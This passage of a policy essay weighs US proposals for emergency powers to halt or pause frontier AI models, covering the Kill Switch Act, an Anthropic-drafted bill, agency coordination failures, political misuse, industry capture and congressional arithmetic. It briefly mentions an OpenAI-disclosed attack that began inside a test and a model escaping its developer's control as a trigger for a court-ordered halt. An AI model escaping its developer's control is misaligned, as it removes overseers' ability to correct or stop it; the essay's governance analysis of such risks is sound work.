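| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nobody directly: release is illegal without taking part in testing | A release by a developer that doesn't comply |
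| National AI Charter Act | Presumably whoever can withdraw a charter | A company's right to operate |

The Kill Switch Act comes closest to a general emergency power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an order would pay up to $20 million a day, which is a little over four hours' revenue for a company that makes $40 billion a year. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have applied to OpenAI's July attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has also lost a third of its staff, according to the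 Brennan Center.

Anthropic's draft would give companies more protection. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered outside evaluators would report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only the department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

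These conditions would make the power hard to abuse politically, but also useless against most of what supporters of a pause want to stop. A lab automating its own research might not meet any of them until very late.

Reports could also come too late. By the earlier calculation for the draft treaty, 10,000 H100s need about 69 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a banned run of that size could finish before an evaluator had to report it. A few days' delay would matter less for full frontier runs, which last much longer. Still, inspectors enforcing a pause would need someone who could issue a temporary order the same day, as bank regulators can, with a court hearing to follow.

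### Objections to dividing it

When several agencies share a job, each can assume that another is dealing with a problem. Intelligence agencies also dislike sharing what they know, because this can expose their sources. In March 2000 the CIA learned that a suspected member of al-Qaeda had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't put him on a watchlist until August 2001, less than three weeks before he helped hijack an airliner. An agency that heard of a secret data centre might likewise keep watching it without telling the inspectors.

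Congress could reduce this risk by making one official responsible for the whole system and setting deadlines for passing on warnings. CAISSI's recent history is still a reason to expect trouble. The commerce secretary invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, and about six months later the White House complained of poor coordination.

Political misuse is a more serious objection, since a president could use stop orders to punish a company for its politics or to help a rival. The Trump administration has already given some reason for concern. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who sits on the Super Intelligence Force, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against labs that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Office of Senator Mark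 Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) reported that five Democratic senators complained in August that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque.

Giving the power to a separate body would help only if the president couldn't easily control its members. Given what happened at the consumer bureau, written reasons and quick court review would probably protect companies better than any rule about appointments. But a president can also misuse the power by never issuing an order, and courts are much better at blocking an unjustified order than at forcing an official to issue one.

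Large companies could also capture the system. They have most of the experts, and several are already helping to design their own oversight. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), people including former government evaluators said the labs seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to win regulations that keep smaller competitors out. Fist and Khan's team opposes any new regulator that would concentrate power in a few companies.

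The government's own need for frontier models adds to the pressure. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz, describes the United States as one of the largest customers of a technology it cannot replicate or easily give up. A pause on training would leave existing models running, but an agency waiting for the next model would still have a reason to argue against the pause. Neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies should therefore control stop orders.

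All of this requires legislation, and the next Congress will find it hard to agree. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats are therefore four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need, and well short of the two thirds required in both chambers to override a veto. Some incoming committee leaders are also resisting a special AI committee because they want to keep their authority over AI. Their dispute could affect which agency runs the inspections, since committees tend to favour the departments they oversee.
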